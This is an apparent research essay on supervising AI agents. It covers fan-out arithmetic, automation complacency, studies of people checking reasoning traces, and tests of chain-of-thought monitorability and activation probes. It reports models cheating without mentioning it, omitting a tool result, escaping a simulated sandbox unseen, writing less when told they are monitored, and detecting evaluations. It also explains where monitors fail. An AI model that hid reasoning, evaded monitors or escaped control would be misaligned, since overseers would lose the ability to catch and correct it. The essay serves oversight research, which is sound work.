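Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to correct the agent. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is NT/IT + 1. If each agent can be left for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or 6, because the supervisor can attend to five others while one works alone.

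Six agents at two minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle, so agents have to wait whenever one takes longer than expected or two need help at once. If both times vary randomly around their averages, in the same textbook pattern as the earlier alerts, each agent waits an average of 2.8 minutes. If the supervisor also needs a minute at the start of each visit to remember what the agent was doing, the average wait rises to 6.4 minutes.

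Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell adjusted the formula for such delays in their 2008 paper *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, which is about drones. They added waiting time (WT) to the time each interaction takes:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They counted three sources of waiting. The supervisor needs time to get back into the details of a drone's task, the drone may have to queue behind others, and the supervisor may not realise that the drone needs attention. If each adds one minute, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3 (10/5 + 1).

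In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, the time drones spent waiting for their operator reduced the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. For someone who could otherwise supervise six coding agents, a 67% reduction would leave two and a 36% reduction about four. These are only rough guides because drones and coding agents differ, but it is probably harder to remember where an agent had got to when the record is 80 pages of text rather than a map.

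The formula was also designed for machines that drift off course or need a new instruction. An agent that is deceiving its user may appear to be working well and has no reason to ask for help. For this kind of monitoring, neglect time has to mean how long the agent can go unwatched before it could do serious harm. If that is 30 seconds and each check takes two minutes, the fan-out is 1.25, so one person can supervise only one agent and may still be too late to prevent the harm.

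Interaction time also depends on how much the supervisor reads. An average reader would need nearly two hours to read everything Claude Fable 5.1 writes in ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of 1.1. In two minutes, the same person could read less than 2% of it. Supervising six agents is therefore realistic only if a short sample or summary is enough to reveal a problem. In the arithmetic run, the summary was not enough to reveal the problem.

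### When the automation usually works

People also monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. Operators who seldom do the work themselves lose the skill they need in an emergency. They must also spend their time watching for rare faults, which Mackworth had shown people do badly.

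Bainbridge also saw that when a computer is given a job because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person, a person can't check in real time whether it is making each decision correctly. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Likewise, someone who reviews an AI agent's 19-minute run by reading a summary can judge whether the outcome looks reasonable but can't repeat the work behind it.

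In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed one. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures.

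Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. People who use automated advice also show a related automation bias, in which they overlook problems that the system doesn't point out and follow its advice when it is wrong. Complacency is most likely in situations like that of an engineer who writes code while six agents run in other windows. A dedicated reviewer with one agent should do better, although Mackworth's watchers also had only one task and still missed signals.

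Some apparent complacency may be a sensible use of time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a person who misses a rare failure because they seldom check a reliable system may still have been checking as often as the risk justified. To show complacency, researchers have to establish how often the person should have checked. An AI company could set that standard for its reviewers, but it would need to know how often its agents misbehave and how much harm they could do between checks.

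In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

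The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, in case of a false alarm, so it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the operator to intervene.

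The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision. They named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency.

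They also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded operators. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. We can't tell from one crash how often test drivers stop watching, but this operator did so with only one stream to monitor, a clear view of the road and a life at stake.

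## Experiments with people reading model reasoning

A reviewer can read every sentence of a reasoning trace and still miss what is wrong with it, whereas the Uber operator would have recognised a pedestrian if she had been looking at the road. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well people understand traces, find errors in them and check the work of AI agents. Almost all of these experiments used short, finished records that people could read at their own pace, so someone monitoring in real time would probably do worse.

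### Which sentence changed a later one

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how one sentence in a reasoning trace influences another. They used 30 traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving primary-school maths problems. For each "target" sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the target. The models always chose the most likely next token, so chance couldn't explain a difference.

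Readers saw the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw the start of the new sentence the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. All 80 readers had a degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered the same 50 questions, typically taking about 44 seconds per question, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

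Readers chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On average, that is two more right answers out of 50. The best reader scored 48% and the worst 12%. Readers with a technical background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to choose between four earlier sentences:

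| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The answer is C. When the researchers deleted it, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", so the model had started to plan instead of listing facts. B looks right because it contains the fact in the target, but when they deleted B, the model could still find the 60 metres in the problem itself.

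The low scores show that people are poor at judging which sentences in a trace affected what the model wrote next. People may still understand what the sentences mean. This question partly tests how well they know the model's habits of phrasing, so someone who understood the arithmetic perfectly could get it wrong.

Asking more people didn't help much, because readers often made the same mistake. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is worse than guessing, so their intuitions were misleading them.

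AI models also have trouble identifying which parts of a trace matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each step of its trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points. In one trace, two steps raised the possibility of an error in very similar words. The first made no difference, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign in its earlier working and raised the chance of reaching the correct final answer from 52% to 94%.

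Du and colleagues asked AI judges to find the consequential steps in reasoning traces from the text. Only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Training helped, but mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, more than half of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges ranked highest were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a right answer. If the wording of a step contains little information about its importance, training human reviewers may not help much either. But the judges were small models by current standards, and the traces came from even smaller ones doing maths, so stronger judges might find more.

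Spotting stated bad intent is a different and probably easier task. If a model writes that it will hide an error from the user, a reviewer only has to understand that sentence, not work out what the model would have written without it. Levy and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that people would miss such a statement.

The harder judgement is whether a thought will lead to an action. Suppose an agent writes that it could edit the program that grades its work, spends forty sentences on ordinary code and then opens the folder where that program is stored. A live reviewer has to decide whether the agent is acting on the earlier idea or has dropped it. Stopping every agent that mentions a forbidden option would cause many false alarms, while waiting for proof could let the harm happen. (The next section covers whether models write down such intentions at all.)

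### Finding errors that researchers inserted

Other experiments give people the simpler task of judging whether a piece of reasoning contains a mistake. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten solutions each to primary-school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and the students had no time limit. Those who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and identified the wrong step 66% of the time. Those who used an interactive diagram of the same steps scored about 85% on both measures.

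These scores are less impressive than they look because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Students with plain text accepted about two of the nine wrong solutions on average, and people who rarely see errors have even less reason than these students to suspect one.

The plain-text group took 65 seconds per solution, or about 12 seconds per step. GPT-6 Astra's 52,000 tokens in the earlier example are roughly 1,950 sentences of 20 words. Checking those sentences at the students' pace would take more than six hours, over twice as long as reading them. This estimate is rough because sentences in real traces vary so much, but checking is clearly slower than reading.

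The kind of error also matters. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had an AI model judge whether the behaviour in 400 pictured social situations was acceptable and explain its reasoning step by step. They started with reasoning traces that an AI checker and two people had found to be free of errors. They left some traces error-free and edited others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture or the text. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Each of 800 online workers read one trace and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

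| Trace | Share of readers who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The last column applies the signal detection formula to the pooled rates. Even for contradictions, the readers were much less sensitive than the hypothetical reviewer in the theory section, who had a d′ of 2.4. If one trace in 100 had a missing step and the rest were clean, only about one in 40 of these readers' reports would be right.

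Readers found missing steps the hardest errors to notice because there was no text to identify as wrong. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models. Some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which would make their answer reasonable. Reviewers face a similar problem when a model leaves something out of its answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the arithmetic run.

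Telling reviewers exactly what to look for might help. When Park and colleagues told AI checkers to look for errors in general, the checkers caught 31% of missing steps, with a 20% false-alarm rate. When the instructions described the types of error, they caught 79% with the same false-alarm rate. Telling them to look specifically for missing steps raised the share caught to 90%, but they then also flagged half of the clean traces. Nobody gave the human readers these instructions, so we don't know whether they would have improved as much.

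Readers reported errors in 50% of traces with a hesitant tone and 41% of those with a confident one. Their trust in the model hardly changed, at 2.6 and 2.7 on a seven-point scale. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence makes people check less carefully. But the percentages appear to include traces without errors, since they are too low for flawed traces alone. A confident tone may therefore have made readers less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling real errors from imagined ones. Under either explanation, a reviewer would catch fewer problems in confident prose.

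Trust depended much more on whether people noticed an error than on whether the trace contained one. Among people who read a flawed trace, trust averaged 2.0 for those who reported an error and 3.1 for those who didn't. The average for clean traces was 3.2. A company therefore couldn't find the errors its reviewers had missed by asking them how much they trusted each run.

### What readers prefer and what they catch

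Real traces are much longer than the ones in these tests. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators labelled 13 traces that averaged 156 sentences each. At the students' pace of 12 seconds a step, checking one of these would take about half an hour. Chen and colleagues also surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who complained that long traces were repetitive and had no summary. Some lost track of which earlier statement supported a conclusion, especially when the model had corrected itself.

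They also read in different ways. One started by judging the model's plan, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for places where the model repeated itself. Two reviewers could therefore focus on different parts of the same trace.

Errors can also become harder to see as a trace goes on. In a later part of the study, a participant examined a trace about baseball statistics in which the model first gave a figure and added "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. A reviewer who began reading halfway through, perhaps after a shift change, would not see the original caveat.

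Summaries are the obvious remedy, and readers like them. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had four groups of 25 people each rate a different version of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions about a short list of facts. One group read the original traces, another read summaries of under 100 words, a third read explanations that a second model wrote afterward, and a fourth read short traces that a program built from the relevant facts.

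| Rating out of 5 | Original trace | Summary | Explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Mental demand | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Frustration | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Readers found the summaries easier and less frustrating, as one might expect. But they also thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the original traces, although a summary of under 100 words has to leave out most of a long trace. They were probably judging how smoothly the text read, because they couldn't see what was missing from it. Bhambri and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone caught an error, so the ratings can't show that summaries help people monitor a model. (A later section looks at summaries as a monitoring tool.)

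Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did measure both in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats, some with an inserted error, and asked which format they preferred. The table gives the results for four of the formats.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct traces | Found the step with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
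| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan followed by its solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, which put a plan first, led to more than twice as many false alarms as plain text, and people located far fewer of its errors. More people chose the series of smaller problems than any other format as the easiest for locating an error, but it had the highest false-alarm rate of the six.

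The exact percentages are imprecise. Each person checked one problem in each of the six formats for errors, so each format had at most 50 judgements, divided between clean and flawed traces. A few answers could account for the difference between the highest and lowest false-alarm rates. Each format also came from a different prompt, so the wording and length of the reasoning varied along with the layout.

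That may explain why plain text did best here and worst in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which presented the same steps in every format. There, users of the diagram were the most satisfied and also caught the most errors. The display people prefer can therefore also be the one that helps them catch the most errors, but a company that chose its reviewers' display by asking what they liked could easily choose a worse one.

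Chen and colleagues' own tool illustrates the risk. It marks suspicious sentences in red and draws lines to show how an error spreads. Sixteen users gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors they found. In a separate test against the annotators' labels, the software behind the tool caught 80% of the sentences with errors, but about 70% of those it flagged had no errors.

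### Checking an agent's work

Besides reading an agent's reasoning, a person overseeing it can inspect the files it has changed, run its code or ask it questions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that software developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Because the code is hard to review, some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct.

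Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. Each person supervised three tasks at once and could watch the browser live, read the agent's account of each action and take over. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect a set of recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

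The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the added confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

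*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how people check an agent's work. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

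In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

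| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two without a targeted check. Most people who missed a defect had therefore made some effort to look for one. Some ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither check could expose the problem. People who produced the right evidence recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that showing reviewers the decisive evidence could help, although people who thought of the right test may also have been better at understanding its result.

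People's confidence was little help in identifying the failures. They rated it at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. People spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% in tasks where they didn't. Activity records could therefore mislead a manager. People also took almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but some of that time went on the repair. Measurements of eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate success from failure.

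Skill and feedback may matter more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. After three tasks, everyone saw which of their solutions had failed. They had fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback, and fixed 51% in the next three tasks. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised more defects as a result. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Reviewers of real agents would seldom get such feedback.

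A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had failed the automatic check, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating. If it holds, it would be a serious problem for monitoring, because a reviewer of ordinary traffic will nearly always have just seen a run with nothing wrong.

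### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have had people watch live reasoning traces for hours while waiting for rare signals. Faults were common in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one, and in Zhou and colleagues' study, where nine in ten solutions were wrong. Park and colleagues' readers saw one trace each, so their attention had no time to decline.

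*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to live monitoring. Participants oversaw Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, by watching playback of its actions on websites designed to manipulate users. They let the playback continue if they approved and skipped ahead if they disagreed. But each person watched only eight tasks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of their assistant's work. A study of four people is too small to show how quickly people disengage or how much they miss.

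To fill the gap, researchers could replay recorded runs to trained reviewers in two-hour sessions. One group would see the raw trace at the speed the model wrote it, another would see it slowed to reading speed, and a third would get a one-line summary each minute. A fourth would review the same runs afterward with no time limit. Some runs should contain openly stated plans to cheat, omissions, or misbehaviour spread over many steps. Others should be harmless but look suspicious, since such runs are common in ordinary traffic.

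Researchers could vary how obvious the signals are and use the curves from the vigilance experiments to tell whether reviewers miss signals because they have adopted a stricter criterion or because their attention has lapsed. Reviewers should also have to point to the evidence for each alarm, because the security analysts described earlier often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The researchers should record whether each alarm came early enough to prevent the harm.

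Such a study would take many hours of watching because signals are rare. Suppose each minute of a run counts as one item and one item in 100 contains a signal. A two-hour session would average 1.2 signals, with 0.3 in the first half-hour and 0.3 in the last. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 50%, researchers would need about 90 signals in each of those half-hours, which would take 300 sessions, or 600 hours, for each group. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, it would take 6,000 hours. Researchers could save time by making signals more common, but the prevalence experiments suggest that people would then catch a larger share of them.

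An AI company that already employs reviewers could collect these hours during normal work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its overseer catches them. It also recommends watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean people have stopped reading carefully.

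## Tests of whether misbehaviour shows in reasoning text and activations

Real misbehaviour, unlike an error that researchers plant in an agent's output, may leave no sign in what the model writes, and then even a reviewer who never tired would miss it. A model's monitorability is how much its record reveals. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes in that record a system's actions, its outputs and any other evidence of whether it is behaving as its developers intended. Most tests of monitorability use an automated monitor, which reads everything and never falls behind, so a person watching live would probably catch less.

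### Why a model might write down its plans

*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, sets out the case for reading reasoning traces. It gives two reasons why bad intentions could appear in the text: a model may need to write its reasoning down to complete a hard task, and it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

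Models need to write out long reasoning because of how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, handles information. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. Results from higher layers can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of its next input. A model with 100 layers, a round number for illustration, can carry out about 100 steps of reasoning in sequence before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the sequence can be 100,000 steps long.

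A model carrying out a scheme that takes a lot of planning, such as sabotaging a project unnoticed, should therefore do some of that planning in its reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read this text because models learn to reason from human writing. But the incriminating part may not be there, since a model could write out only the harmless steps and do the rest in its activations.

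Much misbehaviour needs little planning. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't have to reason at length to leave 492 out of its answer. In such cases, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write down its thoughts even when it doesn't need to. Models often do this, and Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning traces that include "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". The tendency could weaken, for example if developers reward models for traces that look good. A trace with no sign of misbehaviour is therefore better evidence of good behaviour on a hard task than on an easy one.

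### How researchers score monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 tests of three kinds in 24 settings, described in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*.

| Kind of test | What happens | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the model's answers change | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
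| Process | The model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes to the answer | Which route the model took |
| Outcome | The model does a task whose result reveals something, such as cheating | Whether the model cheated |

Outcome tests come closest to the work of reviewing AI agents, but their labels can be wrong. For example, researchers may set a programming task they believe is impossible to pass without cheating, then find that a model has passed it honestly.

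Intervention tests have a different problem with labels. Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least three quarters of the B answers in the second case, but researchers can't tell which ones, because the model would sometimes have chosen B anyway. They can therefore check whether a monitor flags about the right number of answers, but not whether it flags the right ones.

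To score a monitor, OpenAI uses a measure that rewards it both for catching real cases and for leaving harmless ones alone:

g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The score ignores how common real cases are, so it is a poor guide to how useful the alerts will be. The monitor in the earlier example of a million transcripts a day would score 0.94, although fewer than 0.1% of its alerts were real.

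Most of the leading models OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting monitoring worked substantially better with access to reasoning traces than with actions alone. But monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how much reading a model's reasoning trace helps monitors in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). It had agents try to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share of cases that monitors caught rose by more than 50 percentage points when they had access to its trace. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's two explanations are that it had only summaries of that model's traces and that monitors already caught the model very often without the summaries. If the use of summaries explains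 the smaller gain, a reviewer who reads summaries could lose much of the benefit of a trace.

Longer reasoning traces were easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax. Human reviewers would also have more to read.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped monitors, but less when they saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning before it. A reviewer who pauses an agent to question it can therefore learn more by reading that reasoning too.

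### More reasoning without writing

In the December 2025 tests, reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. A year later, however, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, add that some weakened faster than they had expected.

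The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes. The result weakens the argument that models need to write their reasoning down, although 40 minutes of maths isn't equivalent to 40 minutes of planning a deception. As models become able to work out more in their activations, fewer kinds of misbehaviour will require a written plan.

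Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning traces include. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to do this even when told that someone was monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that models in OpenAI's tests followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%. In AISI's later tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

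If reasoning traces become less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions. AISI tested how well this works by telling models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI doesn't name.

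The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring actions may remain useful against elaborate misbehaviour while missing more of the simple kind.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, suggests why this is happening. It measures two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what its written reasoning includes. Models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. At a perplexity of 8, a model is as uncertain,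 on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to reduce perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so monitorability may decline as a side effect of normal progress. draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

A model's design also affects how much reasoning it can do without writing text. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before writing a token. Three passes through the 100 layers in the earlier example would allow 300 steps of reasoning between tokens instead of 100. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that designs which let models reason or communicate without text could rapidly make monitoring much harder. It wants companies to publish externally verified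 information about such designs.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each make a model better at controlling its reasoning trace. This is compatible with the earlier finding about reinforcement learning, because a model may have an ability that it rarely uses. OpenAI acknowledges that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's trace contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the traces of earlier models did. In separate tests by AISI, every model tried to cheat. The models often didn't reason about cheating in their traces, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked.

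Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. If a company's agents are told about its live reviewers, they could therefore write less reasoning for those reviewers to read.

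Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for mutual information between its trace and its output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They applied this training to models whose traces had become less monitorable in three different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces.

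Even so, a trace can predict an output perfectly and still leave out important information. If Claude Opus 4.6 had written "I will tell the user 491", the trace would have predicted its answer perfectly without showing that the tool had returned 492. It is also unclear how well such training would work on a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything.

### Traces that continue after the answer is fixed

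A trace can also mislead a reviewer about when the model settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they used the logit lens to estimate how likely the model was to give the right answer. This technique converts activations from partway through the network into probabilities for the next token, as if the network ended there. They counted the model as committed once the right answer's probability passed 30%, then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet.

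The activations and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended heavily on the type of problem, reaching 91% for one model on logic puzzles that spell out their rules and falling to 4% for another on a planning task. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the model's commitment had stopped changing but the text still read like deliberation. Replacing the text of steps like these changed the accuracy of the final answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so the answers apparently didn't depend on it.

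These mismatches aren't necessarily deceptive. A person who sees the answer to a sum immediately may still write out the working to check it, and a trace with no answer yet isn't a statement that the model is undecided. The method also tests only for the right answer, so it counts a model that has committed to a wrong one as uncommitted. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

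For a live reviewer, when a model makes a decision matters more than why. If an agent appears to be weighing whether to edit a grading program, a reviewer might wait to see what it decides, but the model may have already decided. Readers are also barely better than chance at telling which earlier sentence influenced a later one. A reasoning trace is therefore better evidence of what a model has considered than of when or why it made a decision.

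### How a probe turns activations into an alert

Probes look for the evidence in the activations themselves. For each token, a probe takes the list of activations at one layer, written h, and multiplies each number by a learned weight. It adds up the results, adds a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is the list of weights and w·h is the weighted sum. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 gives 0.95, and a total of −3 gives 0.05. If h contains 10,000 numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions to write the token.

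The weights come from labelled examples. In one simple method, researchers average the activations from examples of cheating and subtract the average from honest examples. The result is a direction in which activations tend to move when the model cheats, and w·h measures how far a new activation lies in that direction.

A probe's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of cheating only if its training examples resemble the traffic it monitors. Suppose half of the training examples were cheating, and the scores were accurate there. Cheating is then nine times as likely as honest work to produce a score of 0.9. If only one item in 1,000 is cheating in real use, Bayes' rule gives an item with that score a less than 1% chance of being cheating.

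The system also has to combine the token scores into a single number, a step called pooling, before it can decide whether to raise an alert. The table shows three ways to do this for four invented runs of ten tokens each.

| Run | Token scores | Maximum | Average of all ten | Average of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary work | Ten at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest, with one odd word | One at 0.90, nine at 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
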